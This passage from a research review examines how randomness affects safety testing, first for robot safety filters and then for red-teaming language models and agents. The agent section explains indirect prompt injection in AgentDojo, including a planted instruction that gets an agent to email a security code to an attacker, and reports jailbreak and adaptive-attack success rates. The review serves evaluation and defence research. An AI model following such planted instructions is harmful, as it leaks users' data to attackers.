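2. The barrier condition implies that the expected value of W never rises from one step to the next. Mathematicians call such a quantity a nonnegative supermartingale.
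3. If the system is unsafe at step k, then h(x_k) is negative and W_k exceeds M/(1 − a)^K.
4. Ville's inequality states that a nonnegative supermartingale ever exceeds a level λ with probability at most W₀/λ. For example, a gambler who plays fair games and can't go into debt has at most a 10% chance of ever turning 1 dollar into more than 10. Setting λ to M/(1 − a)^K gives

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe within } K \text{ steps}) \le 1 - \frac{h(x_0)}{M}\,(1-a)^K.$$

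*Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) traces such bounds to work by Kushner in the 1960s. Starting from the safest state, with a = 0.001, the bound is 9.5% for 100 steps and 63% for 1,000. With a = 0.01, it is already 63% after 100 steps and over 99% after 500, which is almost useless to an operator. Cosner and colleagues used a = 0.01 for a simulated four-legged robot and report that the bound was often far above the failure rates they measured. One reason, according to *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025), is that bounds of this type use only an average and ignore anything else the designer knows about the disturbance.

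Many filters don't even meet the condition on average, because they evaluate h at the average next state. Suppose a robot walks along a path 1 metre wide and h = 0.25 − y², where y is its distance from the middle in metres. If the average next y is 0.4, the filter calculates h as 0.09. But if the noise in y has a standard deviation of 0.1, the average value of h is 0.25 − 0.16 − 0.01 = 0.08. The filter therefore overestimates the average of h by the variance of the noise at every step.

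Cosner and colleagues corrected this by subtracting a constant from the planned value. They sent the simulated robot along a 7-metre path of this width 50 times with each of three controllers. The corrected filter had the fewest and smallest violations, and the controller with no filter had the largest. In a second experiment, they simulated a moving point whose controller tried to drive it through a wall. Over 500 runs, a filter that accounted for the noise had fewer and smaller violations than one that ignored it, but did not eliminate them.

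### A claim of certain safety that failed

*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) claimed to prove a much stronger result for systems in continuous time, that a suitable filter keeps a noisy system safe with probability 1 for all time. Clark, who wrote that paper, later showed with Fan in *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (2023) that this is false for one of the 2020 paper's two types of barrier function.

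In continuous time, h changes according to

$$dh = \mu\,dt + \sigma\,dW,$$

where μ is its average rate of change, σ is the strength of the noise and W is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. The disputed theorem required only that μ ≥ −h whenever h is positive.

Uncontrolled Brownian motion is the counterexample. Let the state x be a Brownian motion and let h(x) = x, so that positive states are safe. The average rate of change of h is zero, which is at least −h whenever h is positive, so the condition holds. The theorem then implies that x never goes below zero, but a path that starts at 1 has a 32% chance of crossing zero within one unit of time and a 92% chance within 100.

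The original proof also used induction, but over random times instead of fixed steps. It divided time at the successive moments when h rises above or falls below a chosen level θ, and established the desired inequality on each interval. These intervals cover all time only if the moments continue indefinitely into the future. But when Brownian motion reaches a level, it immediately crosses it infinitely often, so the intervals all have zero length and the induction never gets past the first crossing.

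The second type of barrier function, called reciprocal, grows to infinity at the boundary, as 1/h does. So and colleagues found a new proof that this type does guarantee safety with probability 1. Translated back into a condition on h, it requires

$$\mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{h} \ge -h^2\,\alpha(h),$$

where α is an increasing function that starts at zero. The extra term σ²/h means that the push away from the boundary has to grow without limit as h approaches zero. Even an unlimited push isn't always enough. If σ is constant and μ grows only as fast as 1/√h, the system still has some chance of reaching the boundary.

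This is because a steady push moves h by an amount proportional to the elapsed time t, while noise moves it by an amount proportional to √t, which is much larger when t is small. Near the boundary, a push can offset the noise only if it grows fast enough as the system approaches the boundary.

So and colleagues list five later works that used the incorrect guarantee. *Control Lyapunov-Barrier Function Based Model Predictive Control for Stochastic Nonlinear Affine Systems* (2022) adapts the original proof "with slight modifications" to claim safety with probability 1, so it probably has the same gap. Others made weaker claims that the correction doesn't affect. For example, Nishimura and Hoshino's *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability* (2022) proposes a barrier function that gives a probability of staying safe.

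The surviving guarantee is hard to use on a real robot. *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021) notes that reciprocal functions need unbounded control inputs at the boundary, but real motors have a maximum force. The theory also assumes that the controller reacts continuously, while a computer acts at intervals. If the noise in the model is unbounded, the strongest possible guarantee for such a robot is a probability of staying safe over a finite time.

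### Zero violations without disturbances

*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) simulates small quadrotor drones and a cart balancing a pole. Users can disturb the robot's inputs, observations and mass, and can apply outside forces such as wind. The disturbances are repeatable, so researchers can test two filters under the same ones.

Some filter studies don't use random disturbances. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated car on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The walls and pillars stayed in place, only the car's start was random, and the paper describes no added disturbance. One version of the filter worked like model predictive shielding, with a fallback policy that had up to 100 simulated steps to stop the car safely. This version had no violations in 100,000 training steps on one task and 150,000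 on the other, with five seeds each. Rewards matched or exceeded those of agents trained without a filter.

The induction argument predicts that result when the filter's forecast matches what happens next. The paper's theory allows for randomness, but under it an action is safe only if every possible next state is safe, and the experiment doesn't test whether the filter could meet that standard in wind or on a slippery floor. A second version, which used a neural network's estimate of safety instead of a simulation, had some violations, though fewer than the unfiltered agents. The researchers had chosen its safety threshold by comparing returns and violations on the same tasks.

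A test without noise may not show that a filter is needed. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a standard linear controller with no filter had no violations in noise-free stabilisation tasks, but its violations became more severe as the noise increased. The paper's learned filter kept the violation rate at 0% under high noise, while a conventional predictive filter could not find a feasible solution. However, the noise appears to have affected the controller's proposed action before the filter checked it, when the filter could still correct that action. A filter can't correct for a disturbance that arrives after it has chosen an action.

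*V-OCBF* (2025) ran the harder version of this test on a simulated ground vehicle, adding noise after the filter had computed a safe action. The noise was 5%, 10% or 20% of the possible control action, with 500 trials at each level. Safety rates fell only mildly. This is good evidence that a filter designed without this noise can tolerate some of it. The test is less convincing as a check on errors in the learned vehicle model, which is how the paper presents it, because a model that overestimates braking power is wrong in the same direction every time, unlike random noise.

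### Filters that plan for disturbances

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, built a filter that estimates the uncertainty itself, using a Gaussian process. This statistical model gives each prediction an error range that widens where data are scarce. Like Li and Bastani's robust shield, the filter lets the policy act only if a backup controller could still bring the robot safely to rest. Li and Bastani's shield fits boxes to simulated runs, while this filter uses the Gaussian process to calculate an ellipsoid around the likely states at each future step.

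The researchers compared this filter with two versions of model predictive shielding and two constrained learning methods. The shielding methods assume deterministic dynamics, so the researchers switched off disturbances and sensor noise when running these methods. The table gives the share of unsafe episodes at the end of training in five of the ten tasks, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Gaussian process filter, with disturbances | Predictive shielding, without disturbances | CPO, with disturbances | PPO-Lagrangian, with disturbances |
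|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole at a target speed | 0% | 0% | 2.0% | 18.9% |
| Mountain car | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 11.6% |
| Second obstacle course | 0% | 0% | 6.1% | 100% |
| Road with a speed limit | 0% | 0% | 2.6% | 100% |
| Hopping robot | 0% | 0% | 2.4% | 100% |

The first two columns look the same but come from different tests. Li and Bastani found that predictive shielding designed without noise was only slightly safer than no shield once they added disturbances, so its zeros here are weak evidence of safety in a noisy environment. The Gaussian process filter's zeros are better evidence, although it had a backup controller and a known safe region that the constrained methods lacked. It had some violations early in training, before its error ranges were accurate.

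The filter's guarantee is weaker than its measured safety record. The filter accepts a small risk at each step, and its guarantee is based on the sum of these risks. For the hopping robot, a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step over 1,000 steps guarantees only a 90% chance of staying safe. The filter calculates the ellipsoids directly because checking a risk that small by simulation would be slow. Reaching 99% confidence would require about 46,000 runs without a failure for every decision.

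The hopping robot also shows that a filter can be safe without being useful. The filter intervened at every step, so the learned policy never acted, and the robot earned the full reward for staying upright under the backup controller alone. In the cart-pole task with a target speed, the filtered agent earned 31 points, compared with 152 for CPO, which was unsafe in 2% of episodes.

In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) trained an adversary to push simulated robots into violations or stop them from making progress, instead of using random disturbances. They tested several methods on 11 tasks, including eight Safety-Gymnasium velocity tasks, with 1,500 episodes per task. A conventional safety filter had an average cost of zero in seven tasks. Its highest average costs were 0.35 and 0.21 per episode, in two versions of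 a walking task.

The paper's own method trains one policy for both reward and safety while the adversary is active. Its average cost never exceeded 0.03, and in those two walking tasks it earned more than three times the filtered agent's reward. The main comparison doesn't include the same policies without the adversary, so it can't show how much of the filter's cost came from the disturbance and how much from errors in the filter.

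### Where the size of the margin comes from

Every repair requires the designer to know how large the disturbances are, which usually means measuring them. Cosner and colleagues estimated the noise for their four-legged robot from 15 minutes of walking under the unfiltered controller. A filtered or newly trained policy may walk differently, perhaps faster or closer to the edge, which may make the model's errors larger.

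The filter in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts motion with a learned model and adds a margin for the model's errors. With the margin fixed, the share of errors it covered ranged from 95% under one trained policy to 0.3% under another. The paper therefore withdraws a claim from its earlier versions that the size of the margin predicts how well the filter works. It also withdraws safety theorems that assumed the data used to set the margin would resemble the data in deployment, because learning changes the policy and therefore the data.

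The filter still worked in some tests. With a revised training method, agents never violated the protected limits when balancing a pole or flying a simulated quadrotor. But the quadrotor violated other limits, which the barrier function didn't include, in 12.6% of steps.

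## Red-teaming language models with one fixed answer per prompt

Researchers who red-team a language model try to draw harmful output from it. They usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which a judge decides that an attack worked. A language model normally draws each answer at random from many possible ones, but many safety tests switch this randomness off and record one fixed answer per prompt. The missing randomness is therefore in the tested system itself, whereas for robots it was mostly in the environment, such as slipping wheels or gusts of wind. Such tests can miss harmful answers that appear once in a hundred or a thousand attempts, even when the measured success rate is close to the true average.

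### From token scores to a single answer

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. It gives every possible next token i a score zᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where T is the temperature. At T = 1, the software samples from the model's own probabilities. A lower temperature favours the likeliest tokens more strongly, and a higher one evens out the differences. Greedy decoding is the limit at T = 0, where the likeliest token always wins.

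Suppose a model responding to a harmful request has only two possible first tokens. At T = 1, the token that begins a refusal has a probability of 97%, and the token that begins a helpful answer has a probability of 3%.

| Temperature | Starts to refuse | Starts to comply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 97% | 3% |
| 2 | 85% | 15% |

The first words can decide the whole answer. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, suggest that once a model has begun to comply, its training strongly favours continuing over abruptly reversing. If so, a service that runs this model at T = 1 and receives the request 1,000 times will comply about 30 times, but researchers who test the model with greedy decoding will record a refusal every time.

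### How HarmBench counts a success

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, wanted to make red-teaming results comparable, because earlier papers had used at least nine different evaluation set-ups. Their benchmark contains 510 harmful behaviours, and they used it to compare 18 red-teaming methods on 33 models and defences. For a behaviour y, an attack g that produces N test prompts x₁ to x_N, and a target model f, they define

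$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_L(x_i),\, y\big),$$

where f_L(x) is the model's answer of up to L tokens, and c is a classifier that returns 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't.

The formula allows one answer per prompt because Mazeika and colleagues, following earlier work, assume that models answer deterministically, with greedy decoding. They make this assumption so that evaluation is more efficient. They standardised the length of the answer after finding that it could change the success rate by up to 30% under older scoring methods.

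With sampling, a single answer to prompt x is harmful with probability p(x), and the expected success rate is the average of these probabilities. Greedy decoding replaces every p(x) with 0 or 1. If some probabilities rise to 1 and others fall to 0, the average may barely change, but a prompt with a 3% risk becomes indistinguishable from one with no risk.

The practice has continued since HarmBench's first results. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026), a study of harmful requests in multiple-choice form, set the temperature to 0 wherever the model allowed it to reduce sampling variance.

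### One answer against 392

A user who gets a refusal can ask again. If each answer is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful answer in K follows from the same calculation as the chance of a slip in twenty steps beside the trench:

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

| Chance per answer | 1 answer | 49 answers | 392 answers | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
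| 10% | 10% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 39% | 98% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 32% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 4% | 63% |

The number 392 comes from a 2023 comparison by Huang and colleagues. They reported that varying only the decoding settings of Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, succeeded on 89% of harmful prompts. An established attack that uses optimisation to find text to add to the prompt succeeded on 31%. They concluded that their method was more effective.

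Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, worked out what the two percentages measured. For the 89%, Huang's team collected 392 answers per prompt, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring model picked the answer that looked most harmful, and the judge ruled on that one. For the 31%, the team collected one answer per prompt. A prompt with a 1% chance of a harmful answer would count as a success 98% of the time under the first procedure and 1% under the second. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to judging a medical treatment by comparing two-year survival in one group with three-year survival in the other.

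They then repeated the experiment with the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat, collecting 49 answers to each of 100 prompts under each of the 49 settings. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% in all but the highest-temperature settings, but the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer in 49 rose with temperature.

Both results can be true because the average doesn't show how individual prompts changed. At higher temperatures, many prompts became less likely to succeed, but more prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small one. The following invented example with 100 prompts has the same pattern.

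| | Low temperature | High temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm per answer, 20 prompts | 100% | 80% |
| Chance of harm per answer, 80 prompts | 0% | 5% |
| Average success with one answer | 20% | 20% |
| Prompts with a harmful answer in 49 | 20% | 94% |

A greedy test of this model would give the first column. The test's average of 20% would also be correct at the high temperature, but the test would class 80 prompts as safe even though nearly all of them produce harm within 49 attempts at that temperature.

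Repetition can also make an elaborate attack look better than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 prompts from a study that had compared 17 attack methods on several models, allowing each method about 50 attempts per prompt. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the best method had succeeded on 88% of the prompts, while sending each prompt once, unmodified, had succeeded on 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unmodified prompt 50 times at a temperature of 2, the success rate was 83%. The two studies used different judges, so the remaining five-point gap is weak evidence that the best method works better than repetition.

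That 83% doesn't mean Llama 2 is dangerous. Some of the 160 "harmful" prompts ask for help a model can reasonably provide, such as tips on using adult dating apps. A high success rate on those prompts reflects a fault in the test set, which more sampling won't correct.

### Plain requests, asked 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, compared greedy and sampled answers directly. They sent 313 harmful requests to five open models without any attack. Each model gave one greedy answer and 10,000 answers at temperature 1 to each request. An automated judge scored the answers from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of at least 0.75 as harmful.

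| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with a harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the greedy test found five problem requests, while repeated sampling found more than 230. The number of samples can also change how models rank. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but with 1,000 samples per request, it gave harmful answers to more.

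Taking many samples also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63% of requests. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests a lower error rate, because false alarms can have affected at most 17.9% of its requests. If false alarms were no more common for Llama-3.1-8B, most of that model's 74% failure rate is real, though a judge may make more mistakes on one model's answers than another's.

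*Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 100 prompts from each of four benchmarks, including HarmBench, and attack success rose steadily on all four as the number of answers per prompt increased. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes prompts for which the greedy answer is safe but 1% to 10% of sampled answers may be harmful.

Few test teams can afford 10,000 answers per request, so Angell and colleagues also developed a cheaper estimate based on importance sampling. They draw answers from a modified version of the model that produces harmful output more often, then correct for the modification:

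$$\Pr(\text{harmful}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)\right],$$

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the original and the modified model write answer x, and h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. If the modified model writes a particular harmful answer 100 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as one hundredth.

The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It can estimate a risk of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer. But it needs the exact probability that the original model assigns to each answer, so outside researchers can't easily apply it to a commercial model.

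Small risks per answer matter when a model is used at scale. With a million requests a day and a one-in-a-million chance of harm on each, a model produces one harmful answer a day on average. Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request, with no intention of attacking the model, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore be far off for another.

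### Refusals that change with the seed

Ordinary safety tests may take only a handful of answers to each request. To find out how often such answers disagree, Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The requests came from HarmBench and the earlier AdvBench, with no attack text added. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures, which produced 70,080 answers in total.

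Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The flip rate is the share of requests whose answers did not all receive the same label.

| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
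| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

Between 18% and 28% of requests received different verdicts across the 20 answers, and 5% to 12% did so even at temperature zero. The figures in the last column are higher than the others partly because verdicts are more likely to differ across 20 answers than across five.

Some flips are not safety failures because the answers only moved between refusal and partial compliance. If partial compliance counts as refusal, the average flip rate falls from 24.9% to 11.4%. An exploratory analysis found that instability was concentrated in requests where the right answer is unclear. Of 112 requests for copyrighted text, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm was unstable.

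The models did not comply more often at higher temperatures, and full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0% of answers. Larsen suggests that sampling at high temperatures may produce text too incoherent to help with the request. A researcher who looked only at average compliance would have picked temperature 1 as the safest setting, but three of the four models had their highest flip rate there.

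Based on results for Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen recommends taking more samples at higher temperatures and considers one enough with greedy decoding. One greedy answer from that model had the same label as the majority of five greedy answers for 98.7% of requests. This shows that greedy verdicts are repeatable, but not that they predict what the model will do at temperature 1. The recommended minimum of three samples is also meant to find the majority verdict. If a request draws a harmful answer 1% of the time, three samples will miss it 97% of the time.

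Some of the flips came from the judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to 154 of the requests, yet the judge gave mixed labels to 9 of these sets. The judge therefore caused at least 9 of that model's 81 flips at temperature zero. If it was equally inconsistent on the other requests, it would account for about 51 of the 81. For Llama 3.1 8B, the judge gave mixed labels to only 1 of 643 sets of identical answers, so the problem varies between models.

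### What a random judge does to the success rate

Even a judge that always gives the same verdict on the same answer can distort a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected success rate as

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where α is the true rate of harmful answers, TPR is the share of harmful answers the judge detects and FPR is the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags. In their example, two models both give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes with the two models.

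Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of Qualcomm, studied the effect of randomness in the judge. They used four existing attacks on five open models and counted an attack as successful only if all k of the judge's verdicts were "harmful". When the judge's temperature was 0, ten verdicts gave the same success rate as one. Raising the temperature to 1 lowered the success rate by 15 to 54 percentage points in all 11 tested combinations of attack, model and judge. The largest fall was from 86% to 32%, with ten verdicts.

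In their introduction, Monteuuis and colleagues describe this fall in reverse, as an increase of up to 54 points in the success rate when a single verdict is used. The fall is what one would expect from the scoring rule. Suppose the judge considers a borderline answer harmful with 90% probability. At temperature 0, the judge returns "harmful" every time, so the answer passes any number of checks. At temperature 1, the answer has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of passing all ten checks.

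The size of the effect is uncertain. The results section describes a set of 10 prompts, where one changed verdict can move a result by 10 percentage points, but an appendix gives confidence intervals for 1,000 prompts. The direction of the effect is better supported because it was the same in every combination.

Requiring all verdicts to agree is useful for finding attacks whose success doesn't depend on a lucky verdict, but it would be a poor way to look for rare failures. If a model's answer to a prompt is harmful half the time, the probability that ten answers are all harmful is 0.1%, while the probability that at least one is harmful is 99.9%. Two papers could both report a "success rate over ten attempts" for the same model and differ by almost 100 points, depending on which of these they counted.

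### When temperature changes little

Several studies have found that the temperature of the tested model hardly affects the result. Wei and colleagues ran their main tests of GPT-4 and other models at temperature 0 to reduce noise. To check whether this had influenced their findings, they repeated the three most successful attacks on GPT-4 at temperature 1, with five answers to each of 32 prompts.

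| Attack on GPT-4 | Success at temperature 0 | Success at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 94% | 84% |
| Second | 75% | 76% |
| Third | 69% | 74% |

The order did not change, and Wei and colleagues describe the results as qualitatively the same. At least one of the three attacks still worked on all but one of the prompts.

More recent results are similar. Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, sent 989 prompts about financial misconduct to nine open models. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the success rate in eight models and lowered it in one, by at most 3.4 percentage points. Several changes were under one point and could easily be due to chance. Continuing the conversation had a much larger effect. One model's rate rose from 53% to 96% when an attacking model could adapt its prompts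 over five rounds.

Monteuuis and colleagues likewise found that changing the tested model's temperature shifted the success rate by at most 18 points, in no consistent direction. They conclude that papers don't need to report the temperature.

These findings are consistent with the hidden failures that Angell and colleagues found, because the two sets of results concern different quantities. Wei, Dimino and Monteuuis and their colleagues mostly measured the average success of prompts that often work. If an attack succeeds 80% of the time, a greedy answer will usually reveal it. The hidden failures occur on requests that a model nearly always refuses, and Wei and colleagues did not repeat their temperature check on those. At temperature 0, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to one of the 32 plain requests (3%).

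Greedy decoding is therefore reasonable for ranking strong attacks by their average success, but poorly suited to showing that a model will refuse a request every time.

### Why temperature zero still varies

Greedy answers can still vary from run to run because computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of addition can change the result. For example, a computer may calculate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because the first sum is rounded to 10²⁰. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1.

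*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, shows that the order of additions in a language model doesn't usually change at random. Given the same batch of requests, the calculation gives exactly the same result. But servers process several users' requests together, and the software divides up the sums differently for large and small batches. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can't see or control.

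To measure the effect, the company asked a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 responses were the same. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the deterministic version took 42 seconds instead of 26.

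The amount of variation differs between models. Larsen found that Llama 3.1 8B gave identical answers across all five seeds at temperature zero for 73% of requests, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 18%. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts to two commercial models ten times each at temperature zero. Answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The same kind of variation may help explain why agents' scores differ between repeated runs at temperature zero.

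This leftover randomness can't replace deliberate sampling. Rounding errors change the outcome only when two tokens have almost equal scores, as with the two descriptions of Feynman's birthplace. If a refusal has a 97% probability and compliance has 3%, rounding won't reverse their order, so a thousand greedy runs would miss a failure that would appear about 30 times in a thousand sampled runs. Researchers who see slightly different answers at temperature zero may therefore wrongly think they have tested the range of answers that sampling would produce.

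### Frontier models without a temperature setting

Outside researchers can no longer choose greedy decoding for some newer models. OpenRouter, a service that provides access to many companies' models, tells developers that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature and two related sampling settings. Its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the same change for Claude 5 Sonnet. A November 2026 entry on text watermarks in Anthropic's *Release notes* is consistent with this. It covers three models, including Opus 4.7, but mentions customised temperatures only for the older Sonnet 4.6.

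This change helps safety testing because researchers now have to test the same sampling settings that customers use. However, each answer is then a random draw, so repeating a test may change the verdict.

It also creates a new way to misreport a test. OpenRouter describes the settings as ignored, so a harness that requests temperature zero may run without an error. Its developers could then describe their results as greedy when the model was sampling. *When Choices Become Risks* used the default settings for models that offer no temperature control and describes those settings as deterministic or low in randomness. Researchers can check such an assumption by sending the same prompt several times.

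There is little direct evidence on how common rare harmful answers are in the frontier models of 2026. Larsen, Angell, Dimino, Monteuuis and their colleagues all tested open models with at most 72 billion parameters. Monteuuis and colleagues left out commercial models because systematic attacks on them would probably violate the providers' terms of service. Wei and colleagues tested a leading model of its time, but with only five answers per prompt. A harmful answer with a 1% chance of appearing on each attempt would be missed in all five attempts 95% of the time.

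Frontier models may well have fewer rare failures than the small open models. Across Angell's five models, the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples already ranged from 18% to 99.5%. But even the best of the five, Olmo-3-7B, gave harmful answers to more than 50 of the 313 requests under repeated sampling, whereas greedy decoding had produced a harmful answer to only one.

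## Tool-using agents tested in scripted environments

Language models increasingly work as agents that read email, book travel or move money by calling software tools. A test of such an agent can remove randomness from both the model's sampling and the tools' outputs. Many harnesses keep the sampling random but start every run with the same inbox. Safety tests often fix the attack too, using a few sentences of malicious text written before the defence existed.

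### How a harness works

The harness gives the agent a task from an imaginary user and a set of simulated tools. The researchers may hide a malicious instruction in the data that the tools return, an attack called indirect prompt injection. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *AgentDojo* that the attack can work because language models receive instructions and data as one stream of text and have no formal way to tell them apart. After the run, a scorer checks whether the agent did the user's task and whether it also did what the attacker wanted.

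Harnesses produce tool replies in different ways. InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark, gives the model a single prepared reply that already contains the planted text. ToolEmu uses a second language model to generate the replies, but that model might also act on the planted text. AgentDojo computes its replies with deterministic code that reads and writes a stored state, so if the agent adds an appointment to the calendar, it will find the appointment there later.

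| Part of the test | Usual practice | What this can hide |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | One wording | Different behaviour when a user phrases it differently |
| Data in the tools | The same in every run | Reliance on details of that data |
| Events | Nothing changes unless the agent changes it | Mistakes when new messages arrive halfway through |
| Planted text | One or a few templates | Weakness to other wordings |
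| Position of the planted text | Fixed for each test item | Weakness to text in other places |
| The agent's words and tool calls | Vary between runs | Nothing, if researchers repeat the run often enough |

Some variation is unintentional. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* lists retry rules, timeouts and rate limits among the causes of differences between runs, and notes that most benchmarks don't measure their effects.

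### One test item in AgentDojo

AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals across four settings: an office workspace, a Slack team chat, a travel agency and a bank. It pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting. The workspace's 40 tasks and 6 goals make 240 test items, and the four settings together have 629.

In one workspace task, the user asks how many appointments they have on 15 May 2024 and wants a summary of the descriptions. A test can pair this task with one of several attacker goals, such as having a security code from the user's inbox sent to the attacker.

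1. The harness loads an invented inbox, calendar and cloud drive. It puts the planted text into a placeholder somewhere the agent will look, such as the description of an appointment.
2. The agent receives the user's request and a description of each tool, and searches the calendar. The reply contains the appointments and the planted text.
3. The agent continues until it gives a final answer. It may ignore the planted text, or it may search the inbox and email the code.
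4. One function checks the answer to the user's question. Another inspects the state of the workspace to see whether the attacker's goal was met.

Both functions are deterministic code, so the planted text can't manipulate them into returning a wrong verdict, as it might a language model judge.

An attack counts as successful if the agent carries out the attacker's goal, so a low success rate can mean that the agent is incompetent. One travel goal required two unrelated actions, and GPT-4o often completed one but never both. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even after accepting it. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo can also present the attacker's goal as an ordinary request, which shows whether the agent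 can carry it out.

### When the planted text changes

Even in the original experiments, the attack's success depended heavily on the exact text and where it was placed. One version succeeded against GPT-4o in 45.8% of cases, but addressing the user or the model by the wrong name cut this to about 23%. Text in the most effective position had an average success rate of up to 70%. Choosing the best of four wordings for each item raised success by about 10% over the best single wording.

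Debenedetti and colleagues warned that a fixed set of attacks was not enough to test a defence, because it is easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack. They designed AgentDojo so that other researchers could add attacks that adapt to a defence. Two years later, most new defences had still been tested only against the fixed, hand-written attacks, according to *AutoDojo* (2026).

An adaptive attack observes how the defended agent responds and revises the injected text. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on AgentDojo, using a small open model. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that had stopped most attacks with fixed text. In 2025, the US standards agency NIST reported a similar result for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new version resisted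 older attacks much better than its predecessor, but attacks developed specifically for it succeeded far more often.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) is a larger test of more recent models. It used 1,024 web-browsing tasks and seven agents, and allowed up to 64 attempts per task, starting with the original planted text. The table shows five of the agents. The last column gives the calculated maximum that 64 repeats of the original text could have achieved.

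| Agent | Success of original text | Success within 64 adaptive attempts | Upper limit for repetition alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 85% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 32% |

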